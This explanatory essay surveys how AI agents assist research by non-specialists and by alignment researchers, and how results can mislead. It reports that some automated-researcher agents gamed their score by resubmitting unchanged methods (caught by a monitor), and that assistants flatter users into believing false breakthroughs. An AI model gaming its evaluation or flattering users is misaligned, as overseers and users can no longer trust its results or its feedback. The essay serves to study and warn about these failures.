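A model read each transcript and inferred the user's occupation from clues such as file names, vocabulary and the documents mentioned, without any user interviews. It was instructed not to treat coding as a sign of a coding job, so a lawyer who builds a script to find missing clauses in contracts counts as a lawyer. It found enough clues to infer an occupation in about 70% of sessions.

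Claude also rated each user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert. The rating depended on how precisely users gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude more often than it corrected them. An accountant who has never used Python can therefore rate as an expert if she says exactly which rules a script must enforce and catches the case it mishandles.

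A session was a "verified success" if a model judged that the person had achieved their goal and the transcript contained at least one firm sign of it, mainly passing tests, saved code that matched the task, or the user's explicit approval. In the table, the expertise rows cover all kinds of session, while the occupation rows cover only sessions that changed code.

| Group | Verified success | At least partial success |
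|---|---|---|
| Users rated novice | 15% | 77% |
| Users rated intermediate or higher | 28–33% | 91–92% |
| Software occupations | 34% | 89% |
| All other occupations | 29% | 88% |

Each of the ten largest occupational groups came within seven points of software workers, and managers did slightly better than software workers. Expertise made more difference than occupation, but mostly between novices and everyone else. Novices who ran into trouble gave up without any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for other users. Experts did only modestly better than intermediate users, so a working knowledge of the subject seems enough to get most of the benefit.

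That is encouraging for career changers, but the ratings of expertise and success overlap. A user who catches an error looks more expert, and her session is also more likely to end well, so some of the link between the two comes from how Anthropic measured them. Comparing sessions of the same kind, month and estimated value doesn't remove this problem. Occupation is also a poor guide to whether someone can program, since a manager may have been an engineer for ten years and many biologists write code every week.

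Anthropic sells Claude Code, and its own models did the rating. The company acknowledges that it can't see what happened to the work afterwards. For research, the most serious gap in the evidence is errors that users can't detect, because a user's approval is weak evidence that the work is correct if she couldn't have noticed a mistake. If novices miss more mistakes than experts do, the real difference between them is larger than the recorded one.

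### Accounts of single projects

In *Vibe Decoding* (2026), a humanities scholar describes using Claude Code to build a website for people who study computer code as a cultural text. The site has six types of annotation, threaded discussions and fourteen sample projects dating from 1958 to 2017, and a working group used it during development. This is impressive, but it isn't safety research. Mistakes in research can be harder to detect than mistakes in a website, because users complain when their annotations disappear, while a wrong percentage in a report can go unnoticed for years.

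A post on an online forum describes work closer to safety research. Its writer gave Claude Code an idea and spent about two hours on the project over roughly a day. The agent turned the idea into a simple experiment with four conditions, wrote the code, made 400 calls to a model, had eight copies of itself evaluate the replies, and drafted the analysis. The post shows that a simple experiment can now take little of a person's time, though it isn't clear that a non-programmer would have done as well. Because the same model designed, ran and marked the experiment, any blind spot it had could have affected all three stages.

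Experienced researchers have noticed the change too. Willison (2026) quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, who used to put together a rough test himself or ask a student for one. He now gets a first answer "basically for free, in terms of human effort".

### Agents with an open question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested what remains hard when an agent can do the programming. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when a model's input data has changed in character. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and a separate computing budget. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

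The agents did essentially all the engineering. They repaired crashed machines, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset complete papers, although the researchers had to patch one bug in the software around the model. Nine of eleven collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. The papers still scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents mostly failed at deciding what to do. The one studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other ruled out six approaches within 14 hours, using small or artificial tests, then wrote a paper arguing that no approach of that kind could work. The paper's reviewer called this a "'proof by example' fallacy". AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same flaws as the human experts, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of designing better experiments. Both left more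 than half of their model budget unspent.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the submissions. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose as a possible bias that some of the core researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at runaway speed. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way when given one of the questions, but stronger models than Opus 4.8 were already available, so these weaknesses may not last.

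### Agents with a fixed score

Agents do much better when someone has already decided how to measure success. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to reduce ten faults in small models, including sycophancy and deception. Each agent proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour, saw its score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. On each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

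closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that improves from 0.60 to 0.80 has closed half the gap to 1.00. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares across three to five tests, so they couldn't do well by improving the model's score on one test and neglecting the others. If a method closes 0.50 of the gap on one test and 0.02 on another, the ordinary average is 0.26, but the geometric mean is √(0.50 × 0.02), or 0.10. For all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen.

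For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. After an average of 6.4 hours, the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven faults the researchers worked on.

Chen and colleagues say they don't treat this as a direct comparison. The researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 noisy scores. The researchers submitted only 30 ideas, or about four per fault. If all 154 ideas for a fault had come from the same pool, an agent's idea would score highest 97% of the time (150/154), and agents would win on all seven faults about 83% of the time without having better ideas on average. Still, trying 150 ideas is a real advantage when an agent costs about $4 an hour and a researcher $150.

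In another comparison, 30 runs started from a researcher's idea, which the agents could improve on or abandon, while in 30 others the agents chose their own direction. The two sets did about equally well. So on a problem with a fixed score, even an experienced researcher's starting idea gave no detectable benefit, and a newcomer's probably wouldn't either. Chen and colleagues still see a role for people in choosing or building the tests and in refining promising methods afterwards. The research took place largely at Anthropic, using its own model.

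### Where judgement comes from

Both experiments suggest that people now contribute most by deciding what to measure and whether to believe a result, a skill researchers usually call judgement or research taste. It is less clear whether the growing importance of this skill helps people from non-technical backgrounds.

On a hopeful view, many historians and lawyers already have good judgement and lacked only the means to test their ideas. BlueDot's *Why you should vibe-code your AI safety research sprint project* tells newcomers with a 30-hour project to let AI write all the code, so that they can spend their time choosing experiments and making sense of surprises. People learn these skills only through many repetitions. Anthropic's finding that expertise in the task matters more than occupation fits the hopeful view.

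The opposing view is that people develop this judgement by doing technical work, so someone who skips the work never gets it. In *Vibe physics*, Schwartz describes guiding Claude Opus 4.5 through a theoretical physics paper without touching a file. The paper took two weeks instead of the usual year, but Claude was sloppy enough that Schwartz, a physics professor, needed his own expertise to check the work. BlueDot advises newcomers to have the same model summarise its code and to keep asking questions until they are confident that the code is right, but someone who can't read code may become confident well before the code is right.

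The reviews in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment contain some evidence for each view. The experts complained of hand-picked examples, a possibly circular measure and a general conclusion drawn from a few failures, all of which a good social scientist or philosopher could have spotted. They also complained that one result repeated earlier papers and that one method's advantage disappeared in a fair comparison, problems that take knowledge of the field to see.

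But the AI reviewers also found many of the general flaws, so an outsider who can only find flaws adds little to what an agent provides. The agents couldn't tell which flaws were fatal or think of a better experiment. The people who made those judgments had spent months on the same questions.

The judgement needed for interpretability and new training methods probably comes largely from technical practice, but newcomers evaluating models in a field they already know can get much of the judgement they need from that field. A lawyer testing whether a model invents court cases is an expert at the central part of the task, though she would be a novice at testing a new linear probe.

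### Convincing results that are wrong

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that alignment research includes many fuzzy tasks that people struggle to supervise. Automated research could therefore look compelling but contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice, even if no AI is trying to sabotage it.

A newcomer working with an AI assistant can come to believe wrongly, within an afternoon, that they have made a discovery. In September 2025, a LessWrong user called eggsyntax wrote *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real* for the growing number of people in this position. They have typically published nothing in the field and have had a long conversation with an assistant that calls their idea important. The assistant may also have written the code or supplied the mathematics.

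*So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT*, another LessWrong post from 2025, lists a new framework for AI alignment among the typical discoveries. It explains that companies train assistants partly on which replies people like, and that the models are very good at working out what a particular user wants to hear. The assistant's praise therefore reveals almost nothing about the idea. Asking it to be "brutally honest" doesn't help much, because if it then attacks everything, its criticism is no more informative than its praise. Kirgis and colleagues had a similar difficulty. Their agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft, but both papers were bad, so nobody can tell whether it would have recognised a good one.

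People don't easily recognise themselves in these descriptions. One person developing a theory with an AI's help read such a warning and half decided it didn't apply to them, because the AI had only organised their reasoning. They carried on, and none of the experts they wrote to replied.

The advice from eggsyntax is to show the work to a different model with no memory of the conversation, without saying whose it is, and to decide beforehand how much weight to give its answer. The person shouldn't take the criticism back to the first assistant, which may well talk them out of it. Next, they should publicly register a falsifiable prediction and test it. A commenter objected that plenty of good science starts without a hypothesis, and suggested asking instead whether the person knows the current state of the field. That is a fair standard, but a newcomer can apply the original advice immediately.

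LessWrong has also changed its rules on AI text in posts. *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, from 2025, barred first-time writers from using any. Everyone else was supposed to spend at least a minute on every 50 words and leave out anything they couldn't verify. *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, from 2026, requires writers to put text that an AI wrote or substantially edited in a labelled block. The site automatically rejects posts that score too high on an AI detector.

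The moderators' reason is that readers take prose as a person's own testimony and expect the author to be able to defend it. Neel Nanda replied that he had relied heavily on AI help for several popular posts, including his guide for new interpretability researchers. The moderators did not object to those posts, but said that even experienced users often misjudge whether they endorse text an AI helped write.

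Because the rules about AI text exempt code, a newcomer can have an agent run a faulty experiment, sincerely describe the result in her own words, and still comply with every rule.

### Two instructions that seemed to reduce sycophancy

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a teacher wants to find an instruction that stops a model from agreeing with users who are wrong. Without any instruction, the model adopts the user's wrong answer on 20% of factual questions, a rate she has measured accurately over several thousand trials. Her agent writes 40 instructions and tests each on a different random set of 100 questions. The best one lowers the rate to 12%. The agent reports that sycophancy has fallen by 40% and adds, correctly, that a useless instruction would do this well only about 2.5% of the time.

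That figure applies to a single instruction chosen in advance. If all 40 instructions were useless, the chance that at least one would score 12% or lower is

1 − (1 − 0.025)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.64

Luck alone would therefore often produce a result at least this good. To check, she tests the winner on 400 questions that the agent hasn't used. The model adopts the wrong answer on 74 of them, or 18.5% (95% interval about 15% to 22%). Most of the improvement has disappeared, and what remains could easily be chance.

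Some of Chen and colleagues' agents deliberately exploited the same kind of luck. A monitor detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to get another chance at a higher score.

The teacher then writes one instruction herself, "Assume the user may be mistaken", and tests it once on 400 new questions. The rate falls to 8%, with an interval of about 5% to 11%. Chance is no longer a plausible explanation, and she could easily publish now.

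But every user in her test is wrong, so a model that contradicted everybody would get a perfect score. She adds 400 questions on which the user is right. The model rejects the user's correct answer 4% of the time without the instruction and 22% with it. If users are right half the time, the instruction makes the model worse, raising the overall rate of these mistakes from 12% ((20 + 4)/2) to 15% ((8 + 22)/2).

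The agent could run both checks within minutes, and the teacher can ask for them without programming, but she has to think of them first. A reader of her first result could have suspected a problem only if the teacher had mentioned the other 39 instructions.
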